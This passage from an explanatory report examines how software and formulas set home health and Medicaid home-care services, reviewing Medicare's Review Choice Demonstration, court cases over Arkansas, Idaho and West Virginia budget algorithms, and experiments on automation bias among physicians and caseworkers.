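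Many agencies also said in the interviews that they refuse referrals from plans with onerous requirements, which points to a harm that denial records would not capture. *Quality of Home Health Agencies Serving Traditional Medicare vs Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries* (Schwartz, Kosar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than four million admissions and found that members of low-quality Medicare Advantage plans were 4.9 percentage points less likely than people in traditional Medicare to be treated by a high-quality agency. Members of high-quality plans were 2.8 points less likely. Good agencies' refusal to work with the most difficult plans might help to explain this gap, although plans' choice of networks and rates could also produce it.

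### Thin evidence about the software

There is little public evidence about algorithms in home health authorization, far less than about nH Predict, which UnitedHealth says draws only on nursing facility stays. Plan and contractor leaders have described portals that use algorithms or fixed criteria to make decisions, but they spoke anonymously, so their accounts establish that such portals exist, not whose they are or how they work.

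The best-documented named product is the myNEXUS platform. According to an announcement carried by the law firm Faegre Drinker when the insurer Anthem, now Elevance Health, agreed to buy myNEXUS, the company served about 1.7 million Medicare Advantage members in 20 states. Its platform was described as combining an "advanced analytic rules engine" with more than 250 clinicians and letting providers automate the authorization of home visits. A rules engine usually applies conditions that people have written, such as a number of visits for a given diagnosis, and does not have to make predictions. The word "analytic" may mean that myNEXUS derived its rules from data on past patients, or it may be marketing. It is also unclear from the description whether the engine could approve part of a request without a clinician considering the rest.

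A notice from the insurer Amerigroup lists home health aides, therapy, wound care, behavioral health and medical social work among the services managed by its contractor, myNEXUS. On its *Anthem Home Health Program* page, myNEXUS announced that from March 2023 it would handle utilization management, the provider network and payment for Amerigroup's Medicare Advantage plans in New Jersey. An agency there that disputed a cut in visits would be arguing with the company that also managed its place in the network. Elevance has also extended a broader myNEXUS service for managing post-acute care to members in 15 states, according to *Elevance Health expands myNexus post-acute care program to 15 states* in Becker's Payer Issues.

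Outsiders can't use denial rates to judge what such systems do. CMS does not collect or report Medicare Advantage requests and denials by type of service, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. So there is no national denial rate for home health, let alone one that separates automated decisions from human ones. Whether a simple rule or a sophisticated model set Joan's visits, it would have no information about her open wound if it did so before the first visit.

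### Traditional Medicare's Review Choice Demonstration

In some states, traditional Medicare also checks home health claims closely, but it lets the care begin first. Under the Review Choice Demonstration, an agency initially chooses between two kinds of review for all its billing periods. In postpayment review, Medicare pays as usual and its contractor examines the records afterward. In pre-claim review, the agency sends the records before it submits the final claim, and may start or even finish the care without waiting for a decision.

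CMS's *Supporting Statement Part A Review Choice Demonstration for Home Health Services* describes the pre-claim review process. Trained nurses at the contractor have 10 days to decide whether the patient qualifies for home health and needs the level of care requested. They can approve fewer billing periods than the home health agency asked for, and they must give exact reasons if they refuse a request. The agency can then correct the request and resubmit it as often as it likes. An agency that chose pre-claim review but skips it for a claim loses 25 percent of the payment, which it may not recover from the patient. The document doesn't mention a predictive tool, whereas WISeR, a newer Medicare pilot, uses technology companies to review requests for other services.

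An agency that submits at least ten requests or claims over six months and gets at least 90 percent of them approved can move to spot checks of 5 percent of its claims. A Medicare Advantage plan could offer agencies a similar reward for accuracy.

Joan would already be receiving care when nurses reviewed her case, and they could see notes from her home. The agency would bear most of the early risk, because it might not be paid for visits it had made. Joan would still face some risk, because Medicare also notifies the patient when it finds that the care does not qualify, and an agency that expects no payment may stop visiting.

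#### Where it operates

CMS first tried a stricter version in Illinois and paused it on April 1, 2017. Commenters said the earlier version had driven many agencies there, especially small ones, to close. CMS answered that its redesign gave agencies more choice. The revised program began in Illinois in June 2019, Ohio that September, and Texas in March 2020. After a pause of about four months early in the pandemic, it expanded to Florida and North Carolina in September 2021 and Oklahoma in December 2023. In June 2024, CMS extended it for five years.

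California is the next state due to join the demonstration. CMS's *Review Choice Demonstration for Home Health Services (RCD)* page, updated on November 2, 2026, lists a start date of January 18, 2027, if the federal budget office approves the paperwork. Home Health Care News' *CMS Moves To Expand Home Health Review Choice Demonstration To California* (2026) reported that CMS justified the expansion by citing "significant fraud" in California home health, including payment for care that nobody delivered. Some providers welcome the program. AccentCare, a home health company, said in 2025 that it supported expansion to California and nationwide. Supporters like pre-claim review because an agency can fix a missing document early instead of losing the payment months later.

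#### High approval rates

The results for fiscal year 2024 come from CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pre-claim requests approved | 97% of 1.85 million |
| Claims approved in prepayment or postpayment review | 84.4% of 49,168 |
| Claims denied | 66,096 of 1.9 million (3.5%) |
| Denied claims that agencies or patients appealed | 4,695 (7%) |
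| Appealed claims overturned at the first level | 51.6% |

Decisions took an average of 4.7 days, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people. A second contractor checked 697 decisions and agreed with 681.

A 97 percent approval rate does not establish that the review is pointless or that nearly all the care was necessary, because an agency can keep resubmitting until its file is complete, and some agencies may have dropped doubtful cases before submitting them. Most successful appeals relied on documents that the first reviewer never had. Much of what the program tests is therefore paperwork. CMS also attributes improper home health payments mainly to insufficient documentation, especially of the required face-to-face meeting between patient and clinician.

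#### Uncertain effects

Medicare's home health spending in the demonstration states fell from $3.0 billion in the second half of fiscal year 2018 to $2.3 billion in the second half of 2024. CMS reports this trend without a comparison group, and no controlled evaluation of the program appears to have been published.

The timing makes it hard to attribute most of the fall to the reviews. Spending dropped most sharply, from $2.9 billion to $2.5 billion, in the six months from October 2019 to March 2020. Only Illinois and Ohio were under review for most of that period, and Florida did not join until a year and a half later. Medicare was also moving from 60-day to 30-day payment periods for home health, and the pandemic began near the end of those six months. Since then, the growth of Medicare Advantage has left fewer people in traditional Medicare, the program whose spending the series measures.

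The national rate of improper home health payments has also fallen, from 12.1 percent in fiscal year 2019 (The Katy News, *Texas Review Choice Demonstration for Home Health Services “Call to Action” Statement*, 2020) to 6.7 percent in 2024. Most states were never in the demonstration, so the decline is weak evidence of its effect. CMS expects to spend about $98 million a year on the reviews in the six current states and estimates that agencies there spend another $34 million complying with them.

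Earlier campaigns against home health fraud offer better evidence of the effects of enforcement. Einav and colleagues studied teams of federal prosecutors and bans on new agencies, using a 20 percent sample of traditional Medicare claims from 2004 to 2019. They adjusted for the government's choice of places where home health use was already growing fast. Each policy substantially reduced home health use, with larger reductions among older and sicker patients. Dishonest agencies may have billed most for those patients, or those patients may have lost the most care they needed. The study lacked the statistical power to examine what happened to them afterward.

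## How Medicaid programs turn an assessment into hours of help at home

When her therapy ends, Joan Pruitt applies to Medicaid for help with bathing, and her state sends an assessor to her house. Some states use a formula to turn the assessor's answers into a limit on how much help an applicant can get each week.

States provide much of this help through waivers. Under a waiver, a person who qualifies for care in an institution gives up that entitlement and receives services at home instead. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), of the advocacy group Upturn, write in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* that Medicaid's home and community-based services support more than five million people and that states face constant pressure to keep the cost below that of a nursing facility.

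### From answers to hours

The process has three stages:

1. An assessor, often a nurse, records how much help the person needs with activities such as bathing and eating, along with her health conditions and living situation.
2. Software combines the answers. It either sorts her into a group of people with similar needs or adds and subtracts dollar amounts to reach a budget.
3. The group's standard hours, or the budget, become the limit on her services.

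Starting in January 2016, Arkansas had its nurses ask more than 280 questions and used a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to place each person in one of 23 groups, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* explained to clients. Each group had a standard number of hours, according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database.

Idaho used software to calculate individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes the calculation for one woman. The software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94. Further assessment answers then raised or lowered that total. For example, the assessor could choose "independent," "supervision," "assistance" or "total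 support" for using the toilet, and the software assigned a dollar figure to the choice.

Grouping people by score creates sharp boundaries. In this invented example, an assessor scores five activities from 0 (no help) to 3 (total help). A person with a total of 5 to 9 points gets 18 hours of help a week, 10 to 12 points gets 28, and 13 to 15 gets 40.

| Activity | Joan last year | Joan this year |
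|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 3 | 3 |
| Dressing | 2 | 1 |
| Using the toilet | 2 | 2 |
| Moving between bed and chair | 2 | 2 |
| Eating | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |
| Weekly hours | 28 | 18 |

Joan happened to dress herself on the morning of the second visit, so the assessor recorded that she needs only supervision. If that is true, her aide saves perhaps ten minutes a day, or a little over an hour a week, but Joan loses ten hours. A neighbor whose score fell twice as far, from 12 to 10, would lose none.

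A budget formula like Idaho's has no group boundaries, but one answer can still change a person's budget substantially. The Idaho court noted that a few points on the assessment could make a difference of thousands of dollars.

### Duties under Medicaid law

For waiver services, 42 CFR 441.301(c) requires person-centered planning. The person receiving services leads the process where possible and chooses who takes part. The written plan must reflect the person's assessed needs, goals and preferences, and it must be reviewed at least every 12 months, when needs change significantly, or when the person asks. The section does not bar formulas, but if a formula has already fixed the total amount of help, the planning meeting can do little beyond dividing it up.

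Many states pay private managed care plans to run these benefits, in which case section 438.210 also applies. A plan must base its authorization on the member's current needs assessment and keep it consistent with her service plan. If the plan refuses a request or approves less than she asked for, someone with appropriate expertise in her medical, behavioral health or long-term support needs must make the decision. That person does not have to be a physician. As with partial denials in Medicare Advantage, software alone is apparently not allowed to cut a request for 28 hours to 18, though a plan might argue that Joan never formally requested 28.

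A state must also give notice at least ten days before it cuts services. If the person appeals in time, the state may not make the cut until a hearing is decided, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit explained in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022).

The Constitution also protects people who already receive Medicaid benefits. Courts treat those benefits as property, which the state may not take without due process. To decide what procedures due process requires, a court weighs what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Most lawsuits over these formulas have relied on due process.

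### Arkansas: 23 groups in place of a nurse's judgment

Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help a person with physical disabilities would receive, up to 56 a week. In January of that year, the state merged two waivers into one, ARChoices, and began using Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to set the hours. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, CMS approved the new waiver on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an "objective tool."

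Nurses still asked the questions but could no longer set the hours. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the program faced cuts. Officials replied that a substantial share of people gained hours. Neither side could show the full pattern because, as recipients complained in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, published by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, the state had not produced data on increases or cuts. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the challenge, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had not projected the size of the cuts.

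The litigation also exposed a software error. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. A nurse visiting a client at home would have known about the cerebral palsy, but under RUGs she could not add hours for it.

*Jacobs v. Gillespie*, the federal case, went to trial in October 2016. Ethel Jacobs argued that the state's notices did not explain its cuts and that the program lacked "ascertainable standards," meaning rules definite enough for people to know what they must show. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas agreed with her about the notices but ruled for the state on the standards. It ordered the state to write notices in plain language that explained each cut by referring specifically to the method and the person's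 health conditions. Earlier that year, the same court had declined to stop the state from using the questionnaire. Arkansas could therefore keep its formula if it explained the results better.

Seven beneficiaries then sued in state court, alleging that RUGs had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia). A cut of that size would leave someone on the old maximum of 56 hours with about 32. The plaintiffs described going without food, sitting in soiled clothing and facing a greater risk of falls (Midpage, 2017). The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favor in November 2017.

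Their legal claim, however, was about rulemaking. In May 2018 the trial court found that the department's public notice had not disclosed the nature and significance of the change in method, and it barred the state from using RUGs for anyone until the department properly adopted the rule. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* describes this as a court throwing out the algorithm. The ruling did stop the state from using RUGs, but the court had not found the formula inaccurate, and better public notice would have fixed the defect.

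The state could not give the decision back to its nurses. A CMS official told Arkansas by email in June 2018 that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion," the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The court had barred the only method CMS had approved. The department issued an emergency rule, but the trial court blocked it and held the department in contempt. The state's highest court reversed the contempt finding in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019, available on Justia) because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of the earlier injunction.

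In January 2019 Arkansas replaced RUGs with the Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA). A nurse from Optum, a UnitedHealth Group company, visits and asks questions, and an algorithm uses the answers to assign an eligibility tier. The state then produces a service plan. One recipient, Jacquelyn Dearmore, 71, had leukemia and other ailments. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's account of her lawsuit, her weekly help fell from 33 hours to 24, and the reduction took effect even though she had appealed two weeks earlier.

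Dearmore and two others sued over the notices and the early cuts. The department conceded that it had mistakenly reduced or ended benefits while appeals were pending. The plaintiffs alleged that this had happened to at least 30 people. The Eighth Circuit allowed the case, *Elder v. Gillespie*, to continue in December 2022, without deciding whether ARIA measured need well. The state later settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices, fix its appeals process and keep key statistics, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. It has also proposed a rule under which benefits would continue automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out, according to an Arkansas Department of Human Services notice.

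### Idaho: a budget built on a fifth of the records

Idaho developed its own formula. According to IHPI's article, when some budgets fell by as much as 42 percent around 2011, the state refused to disclose the calculation, calling it a trade secret. Recipients sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the evidence they obtained is the most detailed public account of how such a tool can go wrong.

Idaho began with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the others had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, about 21 percent of the original set. Idaho's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented. The state argued that the sample was still large enough to be statistically significant, but a sample's size does not correct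 the bias that arises when the missing records differ from those that remain.

Idaho officials estimated that the tool gave an inadequate budget to 10 to 15 percent of the program's roughly 3,600 participants, or about 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the authorized amount. Judge B. Lynn Winmill answered that this average did not disprove shortfalls for individual participants.

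Idaho had once let people ask for a human reconsideration of their budgets, and 62 percent of the reconsidered budgets went up. Staff who looked at the cases thus often disagreed with the software, although the share of all budgets that were too low may have been lower, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask. The state nevertheless abolished the process. It never checked how many people received too little, and it did not recalculate the tool each year as it knew it should. A program manager said that lawyers had advised the state to stop testing during the lawsuit.

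The remaining appeals were hard to use. A program manager could raise a budget only to protect a person's "health and safety," which no regulation defined, and gave no reasons for refusing. At the next stage, a hearing officer could uphold the decision or send it back but could not change the budget. Participants could look at their scored assessment booklet but could not copy it or use it at the hearing, because its publisher wanted to keep the test confidential. Assessors copied scores by hand from many pages of the booklet, so an addition error could lower a person's budget, and the person could not prove it.

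In 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property and violated due process. The court ruled separately that the appeals process was inadequate, and it rejected the state's third attempt at a clear notice. It gave Idaho 90 days to file plans for:

- improving the tool and testing it regularly
- defining "health and safety" in writing
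- allowing people to use the scoring booklet in an appeal
- making sure that each participant had a competent person to help before the state confirmed a cut

Judge Winmill did not ban budget formulas or require them to be perfect. He also rejected a claim that budget limits in themselves discriminated against people with developmental disabilities. A cut could violate disability law if it put someone at serious risk of having to enter an institution, but whether it did so depended on facts about that person.

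The parties settled. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists terms that include a written health and safety standard, copies of the scoring booklet and clearer notices. Replacing the formula has taken much longer. Idaho considered a commercial assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the user's manual. A magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from them throughout the process "defies logic," according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), which represents the plaintiffs. Their lawyer, Richard Eppink (2023), told a Senate committee that he was still litigating more than seven years after winning.

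In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works with both sides, to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says that the state has not yet put a fair new system in place. The state was still holding public updates on an assessment tool in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

### West Virginia: a vendor's private algorithm

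West Virginia used an algorithm owned by a contractor, APS, to calculate budgets for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Recipients challenged budget cuts that began in 2015. In *T. et al v. Bowling et al* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia granted the named plaintiffs a preliminary injunction ordering the state to restore their budgets. Later that month, it certified a class of everyone subject to the "proprietary budget-calculation algorithm," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*.

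In September 2017 the court declined, for the time being, to extend the injunction to the other members of the class. By then the state had developed a new system for authorizing services, which it said met the court's concerns. In March 2018 the court agreed to let the injunction expire for each plaintiff on a date tied to that person's yearly cycle. It dismissed the case that September, after a final order that found some of the claims moot and denied summary judgment to both sides. The lawsuit helped bring about the new system, but the court made no final ruling on the old algorithm and no finding about its accuracy.

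### Which rulings reached the formula

| Case | Notice and appeals | Rulemaking | The formula itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobs* (Arkansas, 2016) | State must explain cuts | Not decided | State won on ascertainable standards |
| *Ledgerwood* (Arkansas, 2017–2018) | Not decided | State gave inadequate public notice | Barred until properly adopted |
| *Elder* (Arkansas, 2022) | Claims went forward, then settled | Not decided | Not decided |
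| *K.W.* (Idaho, 2016) | Both inadequate | Not decided | Too unreliable for due process |
| *Michael T.* (West Virginia, 2016–2018) | No final ruling | Not decided | Temporary relief only |

Only the Idaho court held that the formula was too unreliable to use as it stood. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) reviewed 31 lawsuits and reported harms, and said that judges ordered states to stop using such systems and restore their previous algorithms. That account is broader than the cases in these three states support. Arkansas had used nurses, not an algorithm, before RUGs, and CMS would not let it go back to them. West Virginia had to restore the budgets of a few named people.

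More claims about formulas may reach trial. Five people with developmental disabilities sued over a new way of budgeting their care in Washtenaw County, Michigan, and a federal appeals court let them proceed in 2020, according to the disability rights organization DREDF (2021). But people who sue over notices may find it harder to stay in court. In August 2025 the Eighth Circuit barred a Nebraska woman's suit over the notice that ended her Medicaid coverage because she had not alleged an ongoing violation, ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* reports. A person whose hours depend on a yearly assessment has a better argument, because the same court had earlier let the plaintiffs in *Elder* continue on the grounds that reassessment made the harm likely to recur.

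### Do formulas treat like cases alike?

Arkansas officials said the old system invited favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and that RUGs was "much more objective." Recipients answered that nobody had produced evidence of such bias in Arkansas. The concern is still reasonable, because if one nurse can give a person 30 hours and another can give her 45, her care depends on which nurse comes, and she has no written standard to cite if she challenges the lower figure.

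Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor whose systems states use, defended formulas in IHPI's article as a research-based way to divide limited resources. He accepted that most people would not understand the calculation, and compared it to his washing machine, which isn't simple either. The comparison is weak because the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while Joan can't tell whether 18 hours is correct or the result of a wrong entry.

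A formula gives two people with the same recorded answers the same hours, but an assessor still records those answers. One assessor might decide that Joan needs supervision to dress, and another that she needs hands-on help. A nurse setting hours by judgment might allow an extra hour or two for the hands-on help, but in the invented scoring system the difference is ten hours. A formula can therefore remove differences in how assessors turn needs into hours while magnifying the effect of differences in how they score those needs.

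People with equal scores can also have unequal needs, as Joan and Carl Benning did after their hip fractures. If the questionnaire leaves out Joan's stairs and Carl's daughter, the formula will give them equal hours, which is consistent but unfair. The Arkansas software's mistake about diabetes and cerebral palsy was also consistent, affecting people across the program.

Such mistakes are at least easier to correct than the habits of individual nurses. Once someone finds that a formula omits a condition, the state can fix it for everyone affected. The state can also test the formula on past assessments before cutting anyone's hours. In 2018 Missouri published a draft formula for deciding who qualified for home services, and an audit by advocates projected that more than half of current recipients would lose their services. Osman and colleagues write that the final version removed far fewer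 people.

Osman and colleagues also compared the eligibility algorithms of five states and found significantly different results for the same person under the same federal requirement. In Nebraska, minutes of the state's meetings with its consultants show that the consultants offered to adjust the algorithm so that fewer current enrollees would qualify, if the state wished. The researchers oppose all automation in these programs, and their evidence concerns eligibility, not the number of hours each person receives. It still weakens the claim that a formula simply measures need, because the formula's designers decide which people count as alike and can change who qualifies to suit a budget.

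A state could test whether a formula sets hours more consistently than assessors do by judgment. It could send two assessors separately to the same few hundred people and have each assessor both complete the questionnaire and set hours by judgment. If the two assessors' results differed less with the formula than with judgment, officials would have good evidence for one of their main claims. They would still need to check whether the hours met people's needs.

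### Where a human decision fits

Under assessor discretion, the nurse who visits sets the hours. The nurse can allow for Joan's stairs, her poor balance in the evening and the neighbor who brings lunch on Tuesdays. But the nurse may also be tired, generous or prejudiced, and a state can't easily predict how much a few hundred nurses will spend. Written guidelines and a second assessor for large changes would reduce the differences between nurses, but CMS's email to Arkansas suggests that the agency might reject a method that relies only on discretion.

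A formula with an exceptions process makes spending more predictable and reserves human review for people who object. Its weakness is that the people who most need an exception may be the least able to ask for one. Almost 39 percent of Idaho's participants had no legal guardian, and 859 of those people lived with no close relative. One service coordinator described hours spent gathering records and finding witnesses for a hearing that could last another two to four hours. The state did not pay anyone specifically for that work. A low number of exceptions in such a system may only mean that few people had help.

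To qualify for an exception in Idaho, a person had to show a risk to health and safety. Someone who needed more help to live as she wished, but was not in danger, therefore had a weak case, even though person-centered planning is meant to take account of those wishes. An exceptions process would protect more people if the state automatically reviewed every large cut and required the assessor to explain it.

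The formula's result can instead be a starting point for planning. The planner and the person work through an ordinary week and change the calculated hours where they do not fit. Fries recommended something similar, advising states to give people room to adjust the results and to phase in changes for those already receiving care. He said Arkansas officials did not listen. In Joan's case, the planner would start from 18 hours, learn that she had dressed herself on one good morning, and record why she still needs about 27.

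This arrangement fits section 441.301(c) best, because planning can change the amount of care as well as its schedule. Joan also gets a decision before she loses any care, without having to appeal. But planners need enough time and the authority to exceed the formula. If supervisors question every increase, or if planners come to trust the formula's figure more than what they see (automation bias), that figure will become the limit again. A state would also need money for the increases and a rule for deciding which are justified.

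Requiring a short written reason for every change, up or down, would help with both problems. Joan could challenge the reason, and supervisors could see which planners depart from the formula far more often than others. The state could also use the reasons to improve the formula. For example, if planners keep adding hours for people who live alone in homes with stairs, the questionnaire should ask about stairs.

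## What research finds when people check an algorithm's output

Medicaid planners who can change the hours of care a formula assigns, and medical directors who decide whether a nursing facility stay continues, are supposed to notice when software has misjudged someone. Researchers have tested how well people catch such mistakes, mostly with doctors and more recently with benefit caseworkers. People correct some of a computer's errors, but they adopt others they would not have made alone and reject a good deal of correct advice.

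### How a check can fail

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that automation bias can lead a reviewer into errors of commission or omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong output, such as a forecast that Joan Pruitt will be ready to leave on day 17, and an error of omission by missing something the software did not flag. Judith Sullivan's nH Predict report did not mention her open wound, and a reviewer who assumed the report was complete would have had no reason to look for one.

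Anchoring is the pull that a number seen early exerts on a later estimate, even when the person does not accept the number. Researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a physician reads Joan's chart and thinks Joan needs 27 days, then sees the forecast of 17 and settles on 22. The weight she gave the forecast is (22 − 27) ÷ (17 − 27), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the physician had ignored the forecast and 1 if she had adopted it. Because 22 differs from the forecast, an auditor looking for denials on the exact predicted date would miss the forecast's effect.

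A physician who moves halfway toward a forecast is averaging it with her own estimate, which is sensible if the two are independent and about equally good. In earlier research, people moved only about 30 percent of the way toward advice on average. Anchoring on the forecast does harm when the physician knows something important that it leaves out, because she then gives up part of what she learned from the chart.

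Reviewers can also stop paying attention when most cases are routine and the software is usually right, because careful checking rarely finds an error. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed both this complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention.

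In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not reliably protect doctors from its errors. In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

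Physicians given flawed chatbot recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians given flawed recommendations also made the correct first-choice diagnosis less often, by 18.3 percentage points. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70 percent of participants used it, NEJM Clinician reported.

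The comparison group received error-free recommendations, so the trial measured the effect of bad advice relative to good advice. It can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help clients apply for public benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps. A group of 31 answered without advice, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions into the test in advance and varied how many were wrong.

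Caseworkers without a chatbot correctly answered 38 percent of the questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and a correct one raised it to 73 percent. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds even though most caseworkers answered those questions correctly without help.

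The caseworkers also could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero. Caseworkers said they followed about 70 percent of the chatbot's suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not change significantly with its quality. They advise applicants and do not decide claims, but a reviewer who can't judge when a tool is wrong would have the same difficulty.

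Of these experiments, the one by Rosbach and colleagues most resembles reviewing a predicted length of stay, because the software's output was a number. Twenty-eight pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of their second estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55.

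With the AI's help, estimates of the percentage of tumor cells were closer to the truth on average. But one kind of genetic test requires at least 25 percent tumor cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. Among 560 assisted estimates, 38 (7 percent) moved from the correct side to the wrong side in line with an incorrect AI figure, while only 29 moved from the wrong side to the correct side in line with a correct one.

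Some of those changes might have happened anyway, since no group repeated the task without AI. The result still matters because coverage also depends on a threshold, namely whether a patient needs daily skilled care on a given day. A tool that improves reviewers' estimates on average could also turn some correct coverage decisions into wrong ones.

Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. A coverage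 reviewer who has just approved a run of routine cases is in a similar position when an unusual one arrives.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a randomized trial. Wrong predictions harmfully misled pathologists in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. However, the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so the pathologists adopted about one in ten of its errors. By comparison, the AI in the tumor cell experiment made substantial errors on roughly half the images.

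How often patients are harmed therefore depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong.

Doctors may also be more careful in a real clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the physicians had not simply copied the chatbot. But the comparison did not isolate the cases that matter most for a safeguard, those in which the chatbot was wrong.

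### Rejecting good advice

People can disagree with software too often. In a study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers scored 49 percent without a chatbot and 76 percent with one that was 96 to 100 percent accurate. Accepting every suggestion would have raised their score by about another 20 points. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65 percent.

Doctors have also gained little from a tool that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial in which AI assistance improved diagnosis, but the physicians who used it did not clearly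 outperform the AI alone.

Experiments with written cases don't justify removing the physician from a plan's coverage decisions, because they give the doctor and the model essentially the same information. In practice, a reviewer can telephone the nursing facility and learn that the patient fell last night. Much of the value of a human check in post-acute care comes from facts like this that the model never had.

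But an override helps only if the reviewer has a good reason for it. Suppose a tool makes the right yes-or-no decision for 90 of 100 patients, and a reviewer reverses 20 decisions at random. On average she will correct two errors and create 18, leaving 74 right decisions. Another reviewer reverses only five, four of which were wrong, and leaves 93 right. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that a plan's reviewers are improving its decisions. In coverage decisions, a mistaken override can harm the patient just as an uncorrected error can, because a reviewer might shorten a stay that the software had correctly expected to be long.

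The participants in these experiments were diagnosing patients, reading images or answering questions about benefits. None were utilization reviewers, and none had an employer that saved money when they agreed with the software. Reviewers whose employers do save money might defer more. But reviewers also see similar cases every day, which might make them defer less, since Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced specialists relied less on the AI. The experiments show that trained people can miss a computer's errors in conditions designed to measure accuracy, but their results can't be used to estimate an error rate for nursing facility denials.

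### Time pressure and the cost of disagreeing

Rosbach and colleagues limited their specialists to ten seconds per image for half of the images. Under this limit, the weight of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the specialist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Time pressure did not make specialists abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the limit.

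Earlier studies of time pressure had mixed results, and some found that hurried people relied on automation less. A countdown is also a poor substitute for the pressure reviewers face, which comes from a growing queue of cases.

A copy of the Pakistani trial's registry entry on MedPath lists fatigue and financial incentives that favor efficiency over thoroughness among the likely causes of automation bias, but the trial did not test either one. The case for taking incentives seriously rests mostly on the consequences reviewers face for agreeing or disagreeing with the algorithm.

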